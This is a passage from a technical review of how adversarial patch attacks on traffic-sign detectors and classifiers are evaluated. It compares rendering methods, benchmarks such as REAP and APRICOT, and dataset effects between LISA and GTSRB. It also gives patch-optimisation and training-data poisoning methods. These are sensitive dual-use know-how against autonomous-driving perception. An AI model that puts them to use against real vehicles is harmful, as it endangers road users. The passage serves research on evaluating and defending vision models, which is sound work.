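If the model has a defence, the attack should take it into account. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences. If a test reports a large fall in the success rate but its description of the attack never mentions the defence, the attack may not have been adaptive. Measuring how accurately a defence finds patches does not replace measuring the success rate of an adaptive attack. In the same study, a defence called NAPGuard located patches best, but another, NutNet,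 left the lowest attack success rate.

An adaptive attack on a model trained to resist patches computes the patch on that trained model. *REAP* did this with Faster R-CNN and reported an ASR of 5.1%. Patches computed on a different defended detector, YOLOF, succeeded against the same model on 7.0% of signs. With a separate patch for each sign, the rate rose to 16.0%. *REAP* found no evidence that the defence merely hides useful gradients. However, the 7.0% suggests that its standard attack had not found the best patch, so the 5.1% probably understates the worst case for a single patch per class.

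## Rendering patches realistically on dataset images

The method of adding a patch to test images can change the attack's success rate as much as the choice of detector. In *REAP*, a 10 × 10 inch patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of signs when the signs were drawings placed on street photographs, but on 39.2% when software fitted the patch to real signs in photographs. A real sticker shares the sign's angle, distance and lighting, any of which a digital test can reproduce incorrectly.

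### Pasting, drawing, photographing and simulating

| Method | What is real | What the tester can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting a patch onto a photograph | Scene and object | Patch, size, position | The patch ignores the object's angle and light |
| Placing a drawn sign with a patch on a photograph | Background | Patch, sign, position, rotation | The sign is artificial too |
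| Photographing a printed patch | Everything | Nothing after the photograph | Slow work, so samples are small |
| Simulating the whole scene | Nothing | Viewpoint, weather, light, patch | Scenes and surfaces differ from real ones |
| Fitting the patch to each photographed sign | Scene and sign | Patch | Angle and light are estimates, and the viewpoint is fixed |

Pasting is the quickest method, and it works well enough for comparing patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* uses it with grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. But a pasted patch can face the camera squarely while the object behind it is turned away. Random rotations don't solve this, because they are unrelated to the object's real angle.

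Drawn signs give the tester more control, but the results depend on arbitrary settings. In *REAP*, changing the range of random rotations shifted the success rate on drawn signs by up to 20 to 40 percentage points for many sign classes.

#### Printed patches

*APRICOT* (2019) introduced a public collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. The patches are appearing attacks, computed to make three detectors trained on MS-COCO report an object that isn't there, from one of ten categories. *Segment and Complete* (2021) counts 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, with 6 patches for development and the other 54 for testing. It also added the exact outline of every patch, since the original labels are only boxes.

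APRICOT is useful for testing defences that search an image for patches. It can't be used to test a new attack, because the patches are already part of the photographs. The patches also target three particular detectors, so a low success rate on a newer detector may only mean that the patches transfer poorly to it.

Photographing patches takes a lot of time. The 6,800 digital and 1,960 physical examples in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a study of patch defences, took hundreds of hours to produce. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has 94,000 images with 94 types of patch.

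Many physical tests are far smaller. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one real 35 mph sign, with two printed bars stuck over about 19% of it, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary networks each classified the four photographs and were correct in 6 of 16 cases. The same architectures with the paper's defence were correct in 12 of 16. Even if the 16 cases were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

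Digital and physical results in the same paper may also use different scores. *TPatch* (2024) reports 88.4% success for hiding attacks with digitally added patches and 100% with printed ones. The first figure is an ordinary success rate, but the second is the highest rate in any 150 consecutive frames (about five seconds at 30 frames per second), so the difference doesn't show that printing improved the attack.

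#### Simulators

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, lets a tester repeat a drive toward an object in rain, at night or from another lane. The tool CARLA-GeAR, which Nesti's group presented in 2022, uses CARLA to generate image datasets for testing models against physical patches, according to *Car-STAGE* (2025). *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used one of CARLA-GeAR's scenes, which shows patches on roadside billboards from several viewpoints.

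Simulated tests, like photographic ones, need separate images for computing a patch and testing it. *RAUCA* (2024), an attack that covers a car with a printed pattern, is a good example. The researchers computed the pattern at 20 locations in each of 16 weather conditions and tested it at four other locations. A second test set used 16 weather conditions that were not used to compute the pattern. They also photographed the printed pattern on 1:12 scale model cars, which tests the effects of printing and real light, but not a full-sized car on a road.

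Even in a simulator, the patch may not be rendered as part of the scene. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut in which the simulator draws a plain green rectangle, and separate software finds its corners in each frame and pastes the patch over it. A two-pixel error in one corner changes the width of a 20-pixel-wide patch by 10%. These errors make the patch vary from frame to frame, which a real sticker can't do, and the paper argues that this variation makes attacks look stronger than they are. The pasted patch also doesn't respond properly to the scene's light.

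Their own system renders the pattern inside the scene and can still compute gradients for the attack. It offers 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimisation method, of which they tested 100. In 14 of the 100, the detector missed the object even without an attack. They also retested three published car patterns, including RAUCA's, in varied weather and with moving cameras, and all three became less effective.

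### How REAP fits a patch to a sign

*REAP* keeps the real photograph and renders only the patch. It covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas, which supplies a pixel mask for every sign. The procedure for each sign is as follows:

1. A classifier trained on MTSD proposes the sign's class, because Vistas doesn't label what signs mean. The main version, REAP, keeps the 100 most common classes. The simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 classes based on shape and size, such as "circle" or "large rectangle".
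2. Software traces the edge of the mask and computes its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. This repairs gaps left by branches or careless labelling.
3. The software fits an ellipse to the hull, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly. If the shape contradicts the proposed class, a person checks the sign.
4. The software marks four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangle, and matches them to the same points on a standard drawing of the sign.
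5. These matches determine how to distort the patch so that it lies flat on the sign.
6. The brightness and contrast of the real sign determine how to relight the patch.

The researchers then checked all the annotations and corrected errors by hand.

#### Perspective

For step 5, a point (x, y) on the standard sign moves to a point (u, v) in the photograph:

$$u = \frac{ax+by+c}{gx+hy+1}, \qquad v = \frac{dx+ey+f}{gx+hy+1}$$

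The eight unknowns, a to h, describe the sign's position, size and tilt. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to find all eight. The denominator makes the farther side of a tilted patch smaller than the nearer side.

A triangle's three corners give only six equations, so g and h have to be zero. The patch can still stretch and slant, but its opposite edges stay parallel. Circles also always give g = h = 0, because their four reference points are the ends of the fitted ellipse's two axes, which lie symmetrically around its centre. Circles and triangles make up about 64% of the signs in REAP-S, so most of its patches have no true perspective. This probably matters little for small or distant signs, where the two sides of the patch would differ by less than a pixel.

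#### Light

For step 6, the software changes every pixel value of the patch P to

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where β sets the brightness and α the contrast. It takes β as the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values and α as the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55 for a shaded stop sign, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then β is 0.15 and α is 0.40, so black in the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55. A pasted patch would keep its pure black and white, with two and a half times the contrast.

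The complete image is

$$x_{adv} = t(M) \odot t(\alpha P+\beta) + (1-t(M)) \odot x$$

where t is the distortion from step 5, x is the photograph and M is the mask that marks the patch's position on the standard sign. Every operation has a usable gradient, so an attacker can optimise the patch with the rendering included, as in EOT.

#### The check against photographs

To choose the rendering method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch. They rendered the patch onto each of the 44 photographs without one and compared the result with the matching photograph of the printed patch. The root mean square error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 (presumably in pixels) with the perspective formula and 1.72 when the software only moved and resized the patch.

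The relighting method described above had a pixel error of 0.110, and the best alternative had an error of 0.113, which is practically the same given how much the errors varied between samples. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.110 is about 28 steps out of 255. Digital attacks can succeed with changes of 8 steps, so we can't conclude from this comparison that a detector would respond the same way to rendered and printed patches. Testing that would require running a detector on both sets of photographs and comparing the success rates.

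### Drawn signs against photographed signs

*REAP* tested three detectors with different designs, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, all trained on MTSD. The attacker had white-box access and computed one patch for each sign class. The small patch measured 10 × 10 inches, the medium one 10 × 20 inches, and the large one was two 10 × 20 inch rectangles.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with one drawn sign per class, placed at random on street photographs and rotated by up to 15 degrees. They set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that miss rates without a patch were similar in both tests. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class.

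| Detector | Small, drawn | Small, REAP-S | Medium, drawn | Medium, REAP-S | Large, drawn | Large, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 72.6 | 38.4 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 77.3 | 23.5 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 81.7 | 34.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
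| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

Attack success rates were higher on drawn signs in every comparison. Drawn signs also made comparisons between detectors misleading. With the small patch, YOLOF looks 15 points more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but the two are practically equal on REAP-S.

The paper's text and results table give different figures for how much the small patch raised the miss rate on REAP-S. The text gives 8 to 12 points, while the table shows rises of 30.3 points for Faster R-CNN, 31.5 for YOLOF and 23.4 for DINO. The table is more credible because its miss rates are consistent with its success rates, as the earlier calculation for Faster R-CNN showed. The table also contradicts the paper's conclusion that the patch fools undefended models on "less than 28%" of signs, since even the lowest rate is 28.0%.

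On the main version, with 100 classes, the text and table agree that the miss rate rose by 11 to 18 points.

#### Differences between sign classes

The table below shows the results for the small patch on Faster R-CNN. The second column is calculated from the sign dimensions that *REAP* assumes. It leaves out diamonds and pentagons, whose area doesn't follow clearly from the published width and height.

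| Sign class | Share of the sign under the patch | Success on drawn signs | Success on REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 100% | 62.0% |
| Triangle | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Square | 18% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Circle | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Octagon | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |

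The paper describes the success rates on drawn signs and on signs in photographs as poorly correlated, and says that the order of the classes isn't preserved. Some classes do change places, such as large rectangles, which are easier to attack than medium ones when drawn but harder in photographs. Over all 11 classes, though, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF, where 1 would mean the same order. Results on drawn signs therefore indicate fairly well which classes are easier to attack. They predict the success rate in photographs poorly, since circles and squares are both near 100% when drawn but at 26% and 80% in photographs.

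#### The effect of light

Without relighting, the small patch's success rate on REAP-S signs was 14 percentage points higher against Faster R-CNN and 23 points higher against YOLOF. These increases are about two-fifths and almost half, respectively, of the gap between drawn and photographed signs. The rest of the gap may come from the variety of real signs, which can be worn, dirty or partly covered, while all drawn signs of a class are identical.

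Perspective mattered much less than relighting. The mAP of Faster R-CNN under attack fell from 53.2 to 49.9 when the software only moved and resized the patch, and to 39.3 without relighting. Relighting is therefore the better choice for a tester who has time to improve only one part of a simple pasting script.

The relighting settings also affect the results. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th gave the patch more contrast and lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by a further 5 points. The researchers chose the 20th and 80th because they gave the smallest pixel error on the 44 pairs, so the benchmark's success rates depend partly on that small sample.

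### Adversarially trained detectors

The researchers also trained each detector on images with patches, computing a new patch for each sign during training. On REAP-S, this reduced the small patch's success rate from 39.2% to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN and from 38.9% to 12.7% for YOLOF. On drawn signs, the rate for YOLOF fell only from 88.6% to 73.4%, so someone who tested only on those might reject a defence that works much better on photographs.

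The protection is weaker against larger patches. The large patch still succeeded on 53.6% of signs with the trained Faster R-CNN and on 64.3% with the trained YOLOF. So the paper's statement that adversarial training may be enough to protect against real patches holds at best for small ones.

DINO is the exception, with a success rate of 4.3% even for the large patch. Part of the reason may be that REAP-S mostly classifies signs by shape, so a detector that reports "circle" is correct even if it can't tell a speed limit from a no-entry sign. When the researchers covered whole signs with a patch, the trained DINO still gave the correct class for about a third of them and mainly confused signs of the same shape but different size. On the main version, which has 100 classes, covering the sign raised the success rate against this detector from 66% to 78%.

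### Do patches threaten less than believed?

*REAP* concludes that patch attacks are much less effective under realistic conditions, and that patches on signs are a smaller threat than earlier research suggested. The comparison with drawn signs supports the first conclusion well. The second depends on how close the tested patches come to the best an attacker could make, and there are several reasons to think they fall short.

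The attacker computed each patch on only 50 images per class for REAP-S and 5 per class for the main version. The researchers set these limits to keep enough signs for testing, and they acknowledge that more images might help the attacker. A real attacker could photograph hundreds of stop signs in a few days or take images from a public dataset. Adding random colour changes or noise to the few available images made almost no difference.

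The experiment also used only two attack methods, RP2 and DPatch, each with two optimisers. The main results come from DPatch with PGD, which was consistently strong against the adversarially trained detectors but not the best choice for the others:

| Detector | Reported attack | Best of the four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| YOLOF | 38.9% | 48.0% |
| DINO | 28.0% | 31.6% |

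Using a different combination raises the rate for pentagons on YOLOF from 41.4% to 84.3%. An attacker who wants to hide one type of sign would try several methods and keep the best. Newer methods might do better.

A third problem is that the benchmark assumes every sign in a class is the same size. The researchers applied American expressway standards to photographs from around the world, because a sign's true size can't be determined from the images. Stop signs, for example, come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches. The benchmark treats them all as 36 inches wide, so its small patch always covers about 9% of the sign. The same patch would cover 21% of a real 24-inch sign and only 5% of a 48-inch one. In the table of sign classes, the success rate is above 60% for every class where the patch covers at least 18% of the sign, and below 35% for every class where it covers 15% or less. The classes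 differ in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that an error in the assumed size could change the result considerably. If many of the photographed signs are smaller than the American standard, REAP-S understates the danger from a real 10-inch sticker.

White-box access, by contrast, probably raises the success rates, since an attacker who doesn't know the detector would do worse. Patch size also matters. The large patch, about as big as the stickers in earlier physical tests, succeeded on 82% to 86% of signs with the undefended detectors. *REAP* is therefore consistent with the high success rates in those tests, but it shows that smaller patches work less often and that drawn signs exaggerate their effect.

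### Reconstructing a real scene

A photograph shows a sign from one viewpoint, so REAP can't show how a patch's effect changes as a car approaches. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by turning photographs of a real place into a 3D model. It is the closest successor to REAP, but it tests different patches and models, so its results don't update REAP's success rates. The paper groups REAP with APRICOT as a benchmark of real photographs, although only APRICOT's patches were physically present when the photographs were taken.

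They photograph a scene from many sides and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They then compute a patch on one chosen view, attach it to the sign's surface in the reconstruction, and render the scene from new viewpoints.

To check the method, they printed the patches and photographed them in seven scenes, about 305 times per scene on average. Three scenes contained traffic signs, and the others contained a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They then rendered the same views twice, once with the patch built into the 3D model and once with it pasted onto the rendered image after a geometric adjustment. The table shows how often an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

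| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in the 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
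| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The close agreement over all images that Yuan and Zhang emphasise, 46.0% against 45.3%, comes partly from errors that cancel out. Within the eight groups, the 3D model is off by about 6 percentage points on average and the pasted patch by about 19. Pasting does worst at close range and a steep angle, where it predicts 60% success for a patch that almost never works.

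Beyond three metres, which matters most for driving, the order reverses. The 3D model overstates the success rate by 15 to 17 points, while pasting understates it by 11 to 12, so a more elaborate rendering isn't always more accurate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and camera position have more effect when the object is small in the image.

They also applied the method to 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset, using hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The patches worked best near the view the attacker had computed them for, and their effect dropped quickly as the distance or angle changed. The drop was steeper on one side, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Most signs in such recordings are probably more than three metres away, where the printed tests showed the largest errors, so the measured effects may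 be too high.

In a separate test on everyday objects, patches computed without EOT had almost no effect away from the original view. Simulating changes in angle and size during the optimisation helped most, while blur and noise alone did almost nothing. REAP similarly found that random noise and colour changes didn't strengthen its patches.

Testers can check any of these rendering methods as Yuan and Zhang did, by printing a few patches and comparing success rates at the distances their claim covers. The 44 photographed pairs from REAP would allow a first check. With so few pairs, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the check would reveal only large rendering errors.

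## Separating the dataset's effect from the model's

Papers that report attacks on both LISA and GTSRB usually use a different network for each dataset. If the two success rates differ, readers can't tell whether the images or the networks caused the difference.

### Two datasets, two networks

Most of these papers use the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2017, the small LISA-CNN for LISA and the larger GTSRB-CNN for GTSRB. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues cast simulated triangular shadows on signs and searched for positions that caused any wrong label. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of LISA images and 90.47% of GTSRB images.

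Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, also found LISA easier to attack. They simulated an infrared lamp shining through a printed film onto a sign. In dim light, they could get a stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit in 98.49% of cases on LISA and 76.42% on GTSRB. The attack also weakened more slowly on LISA as the surroundings got brighter, which they attribute to LISA's size and its smaller number of classes. That may be right, but they also used a different network for each dataset.

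The order can also reverse. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) attacked the same two architectures with simulated coloured light reflected from a mirror. On stop signs, they report 100% success for GTSRB-CNN and 68.5% to 97.5% for LISA-CNN.

Some researchers test only one of the pair. Etim and Szefer (2025) used only LISA-CNN in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* because it is the most common model, and they expected their ideas to apply equally to others. That expectation needs testing, since LISA-CNN may be unusually easy to fool.

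### Eight networks on both datasets

Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) trained eight architectures on each dataset instead of keeping the usual pairs of model and dataset. Three were established sign classifiers: LISA-CNN (about 0.7 million parameters), GTSRB-CNN (about 16.6 million) and CNN-STN (about 0.9 million). CNN-STN contains a spatial transformer, a module that learns to shift, rotate and rescale the image before the rest of the network classifies it. The other five were general image classifiers: ResNet18, MobileNetv2, DenseNet-121, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. All eight trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same settings.

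The attack was white-box and targeted, and it had two stages:

1. The attacker optimises a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates it in a few places. The places where it exceeds a threshold become the mask.
2. The attacker starts again with a new perturbation inside the mask. At every step, the software randomly changes the image's rotation, position, brightness and saturation, as in EOT.

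The "inconspicuous" version of the attack also penalises differences between the colour channels, which pushes the perturbation towards white, grey and black, like dirt or graffiti. The "visible" version drops this penalty in the second stage, uses a lower mask threshold and runs for 50,000 rounds instead of 20,000. A higher success rate for the visible attack could therefore come from the extra colours, the larger mask or the longer optimisation.

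#### The digital test

The digital results are one label and one confidence score for each combination of network, sign and attack, so they don't give success rates. On LISA, the inconspicuous attack made ResNet18 classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" with 30.88% confidence, and the visible attack raised this to 89.37%. LISA-CNN was the easiest network to attack, while Pavlitska and colleagues describe MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 as resistant to both attacks.

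The GTSRB-trained networks made errors on unaltered signs even though they classified 96% to 99% of GTSRB's test images correctly. MobileNetv2 classified the unaltered stop sign with 87.37% confidence after training on LISA, but only 37.04% after training on GTSRB. The stop sign picture was probably unlike GTSRB's photographs, which makes the comparison between the datasets less fair.

#### The printed test

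The team ran the printed stop-sign test described earlier on the three established architectures, with the signs pinned to a white wall. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's label.

| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
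| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A paper with the usual pairs would have reported only two of the inconspicuous results, 100% for LISA-CNN on LISA and 2.71% for GTSRB-CNN on GTSRB. The full table allows two ways of splitting this gap of 97.29 points. One changes the dataset first and then the network, and the other does the reverse:

$$97.29 = \underbrace{(100-1.71)}_{\text{dataset}} + \underbrace{(1.71-2.71)}_{\text{network}} = 98.29 - 1.00$$

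$$97.29 = \underbrace{(100-52.01)}_{\text{network}} + \underbrace{(52.01-2.71)}_{\text{dataset}} = 47.99 + 49.30$$

The first calculation attributes the whole gap to the dataset, and the second attributes about half. Both are correct because the dataset's effect depends on the network, which is called an interaction in statistics. For the visible attack, the two calculations attribute 61 and 56 of the 95 points to the dataset. By either calculation, training on LISA was associated with much higher success rates for these two networks.

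CNN-STN doesn't fit this pattern. The visible attack failed completely on LISA and succeeded in every frame on GTSRB. The paper reports in its text that the attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of four real-world cases, but its table shows success in only one. On LISA, the digital versions produced the attacker's label with up to 99.99% confidence, but the printed signs never did. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the perturbations were too faint to survive printing, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the discrepancy.

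The test supports the claim that results from one network aren't enough to characterize a dataset. It is much weaker evidence that LISA makes classifiers easier to attack in general. Each percentage comes from the printed sign for one attack on one trained network, and retraining the same network from a different random start might change the result. LISA had the higher rate in four of the six comparisons, GTSRB in one, and one was a tie. Even if the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

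#### Are general classifiers harder to attack?

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the established sign classifiers are more susceptible than the general ones. Results from other studies give this some support. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 still classified 61.4% and 56.7% of GTSRB images correctly under a shadow attack, while the attack by Zhong and colleagues reduced GTSRB-CNN's accuracy to less than 10%. However, the shadows in the two studies may have differed in strength.

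Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, found no such advantage. They trained GTSRB-CNN and three general classifiers on one Chinese dataset with 58 classes, then attacked each with a patch along the sign's edge. The highest success rates reached during 100 rounds of optimisation were 84.09% for GTSRB-CNN, 80.08% for ResNet50, 89.23% for ResNet18 and 91.95% for MobileNetV3. Reporting the highest rate favours the attacker. The test used 265 images that all four networks had classified correctly, so ordinary errors don't affect the comparison, but some of those images came from the training data. GTSRB-CNN may be relatively weak against some attacks and not others, and the study didn't include LISA-CNN.

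### Clean accuracy close to 100%

Clean accuracy can't show which network or dataset is better, because many results are close to 100%. In the 2024 comparison, LISA-CNN scored 99.71% and ResNet18 scored 99.85% on roughly 1,367 LISA test images, a difference of two errors. Their 95% confidence intervals, about 99.25% to 99.92% and 99.47% to 99.98%, largely overlap. On GTSRB's larger test set, the eight networks made between about 72 and 498 errors, which separates the best from the worst much more clearly.

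Accuracy on GTSRB is also close to its maximum. *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* reports perfect classification on GTSRB, BelgiumTS's cropped signs and DITS, an Italian collection. Its method combines several classifiers over successive images of the same sign. According to the paper, the photographs mostly show nearly ideal conditions and may not represent what a vehicle encounters.

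The choice of test images can matter more than the differences between networks. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) tested the same LISA-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues had trained. The network had scored 91% in Eykholt and colleagues' evaluation, but it correctly classified every unaltered sign in the 2021 paper's photographs.

The same ceiling effect can hide differences in attack success rates. Zhong and colleagues repeated their test with shadows of different darkness. The attack's success rate was 2.6 percentage points higher against LISA-CNN than against GTSRB-CNN with the darkest shadows, and 9.3 points higher with one of the lighter ones. A tester who used only the darkest shadows would have concluded that the two models were nearly equal. Comparisons should therefore include attacks weak enough to fail regularly.

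### Which dataset is harder?

Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks on GTSRB in the digital test to the dataset's greater complexity, meaning more images and classes. They suspect that LISA's small size explains the results for the printed signs. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, call LISA the more challenging dataset because its images vary more and contain more noise.

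Tadessa and colleagues did not test on GTSRB, and they cite a paper about licence plates for the comparison. They trained on all 47 LISA classes, and their network reached a clean accuracy of only 84.93%. PGD with ε = 0.05 reduced this to 12.40%. The network trained for 10 epochs, compared with 100 in the study by Pavlitska and colleagues, so the dataset may not be the cause of the low clean accuracy.

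The two groups describe different versions of LISA, one without the rare classes and one with them. They also use "harder" in different senses. A dataset can be harder to classify without making the resulting model harder to attack.

GTSRB may appear harder to classify than LISA largely because its official split is stricter. All eight networks in the 2024 comparison were less accurate on GTSRB, but its official test set contains only physical signs that are absent from the training set, while the LISA split may have put pictures of the same sign in both sets. ResNet18 scored 99.85% on LISA and 99.18% on GTSRB's official split. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) reports 99.90% for ResNet18 on GTSRB with the split of 31,367 to 7,842 images discussed earlier, which puts pictures of at least one sign in both sets. The training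 settings also differed, so the split may not account for all of the difference between the two GTSRB scores.

### Possible causes of the gap

The number of classes is probably not the main reason attacks succeed more often on LISA. LISA has fewer classes, which should make targeted attacks easier, because fewer labels compete with the target, and untargeted attacks harder, because fewer wrong labels are available. Yet the untargeted attacks by Zhong and colleagues and by Zimmer and colleagues also succeeded more often on LISA.

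A test with only stop signs supports the same conclusion. *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks* attacked two detectors on stop signs from MS-COCO and LISA. Without an attack, YOLOv8 scored 98.03% on MS-COCO and 96.71% on LISA. With one type of patch, it scored 73.48% on MS-COCO and 49.16% on LISA. The score was also lower on LISA for the other three combinations of detector and patch. The size of the signs in the photographs might explain the difference, since a detector has fewer pixels to use when a sign is small. The number of classes can't explain it, because both sets contain only stop signs.

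The GTSRB networks were trained on 39,209 images and the LISA networks on about 5,467. But the printed test used only stop signs, which are unusually common in LISA. If the 16-class version keeps all 1,821 of them, about 1,460 were available for training, more than the 912 images in an average GTSRB class. So a general shortage of data is unlikely to explain why LISA-CNN failed on stop signs, unless most of the stop-sign images show the same few signs.

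Dataset size also affects how long a network trains. With 100 epochs and 64 images per step, training updated the GTSRB networks' parameters about 61,000 times and the LISA networks' about 8,500 times. An apparent effect of dataset size could therefore come from longer training.

Researchers disagree about the quality of LISA's images. Tadessa and colleagues value them for their blur and changing light, whereas *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) says they were taken in controlled settings. Some papers also filter the images by quality. Zhong and colleagues removed dark images from both datasets, while *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* chose the 16 LISA signs with the best image quality to avoid extreme blur. That left 4,657 images, about a third fewer than the 6,834 in the other 16-class version, so two papers that report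 results on "LISA with 16 classes" can have used rather different images.

**Resolution.** Pavlitska and colleagues resized both datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, so input size doesn't explain their results, although the original photographs may have differed in sharpness. Input size does matter when comparing their work with that of Tadessa and colleagues, who used 128 × 128 pixels. A colour image of that size has 49,152 values instead of 3,072, so in the linear model described earlier, the same ε can shift the output 16 times as far if the average weight stays the same.

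Within GTSRB alone, the attack's success depended on both the starting sign and the target class. Zimmer and colleagues got a lower speed limit misclassified as the highest one in 99.9% of cases, compared with 76.42% for a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit. This 23-point difference is slightly larger than the 22-point gap between LISA and GTSRB for stop signs. The starting sign mattered even among speed limits. In brighter light, a 70 km/h sign was misclassified as 20 km/h in 99.33% of cases, but a 60 km/h sign in only 81.33%.

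Some labels also appear more often than others among a model's errors. In Etim and Szefer's experiments, LISA-CNN most often misread signs with stickers as pedestrian crossings, so an attacker would probably succeed more often with that target label than with a speed limit. GTSRB has no "Speed Limit 45" class, so Pavlitska and colleagues couldn't use the same target for stop signs on both datasets.

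*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, lists further properties, including how far apart the classes are and how accurate the labels are. None of the sign studies measured these, so they remain possible causes.

### A poisoning attack on two datasets

Hapuarachchi and colleagues provide a second comparison with a fixed architecture, but with a different type of attack. They trained ResNet18 on altered images from GTSRB and from the Chinese dataset CTSRD, then tested it on unaltered images.

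Their method, the error-minimising attack, reverses the aim of PGD:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the training images easier to classify. The algorithm alternates between adjusting δ and adjusting the network's parameters θ until the network classifies 99% of the altered images correctly. All images of a class receive the same faint pattern, so a network trained on them can learn the pattern instead of the sign's features. Signs on the road lack the pattern, which leaves the network with little basis for classifying them.

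| Largest change to the training images | Accuracy on GTSRB | Accuracy on CTSRD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 98.56% |
| 4/255 | 52.10% | 70.26% |
| 8/255 | 22.38% | 45.44% |
| 16/255 | 10.6% | 25.18% |

The damage was greater on GTSRB at every strength, so having more images didn't protect it. Training length may again be part of the reason. Both networks trained for 20 epochs, but GTSRB has over nine times as many training images as CTSRD, so its network had proportionally more opportunities to learn the false pattern. The datasets also differ in their photographs and number of classes (58 in CTSRD, 43 in GTSRB). The study reports only one random start. The experiment rules out architecture as the cause of the gap but doesn't identify which property of the data was responsible.

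These figures also assume that the attacker can alter every training image. When 5% of the images were clean, accuracy rose above 90%. On GTSRB, 5% is about 1,570 images, so a manufacturer with a modest collection of its own clean images would largely defeat this attack.

### A controlled comparison

To separate the possible causes, a tester can change one property of the data at a time. Four versions of the training data are enough for the main ones:

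| Training data | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, common subset | 16 | 5,467 |
| GTSRB, reduced in classes and size | 16 | 5,467 |
| GTSRB, reduced in size only | 43 | 5,467 |
| GTSRB, complete | 43 | 39,209 |

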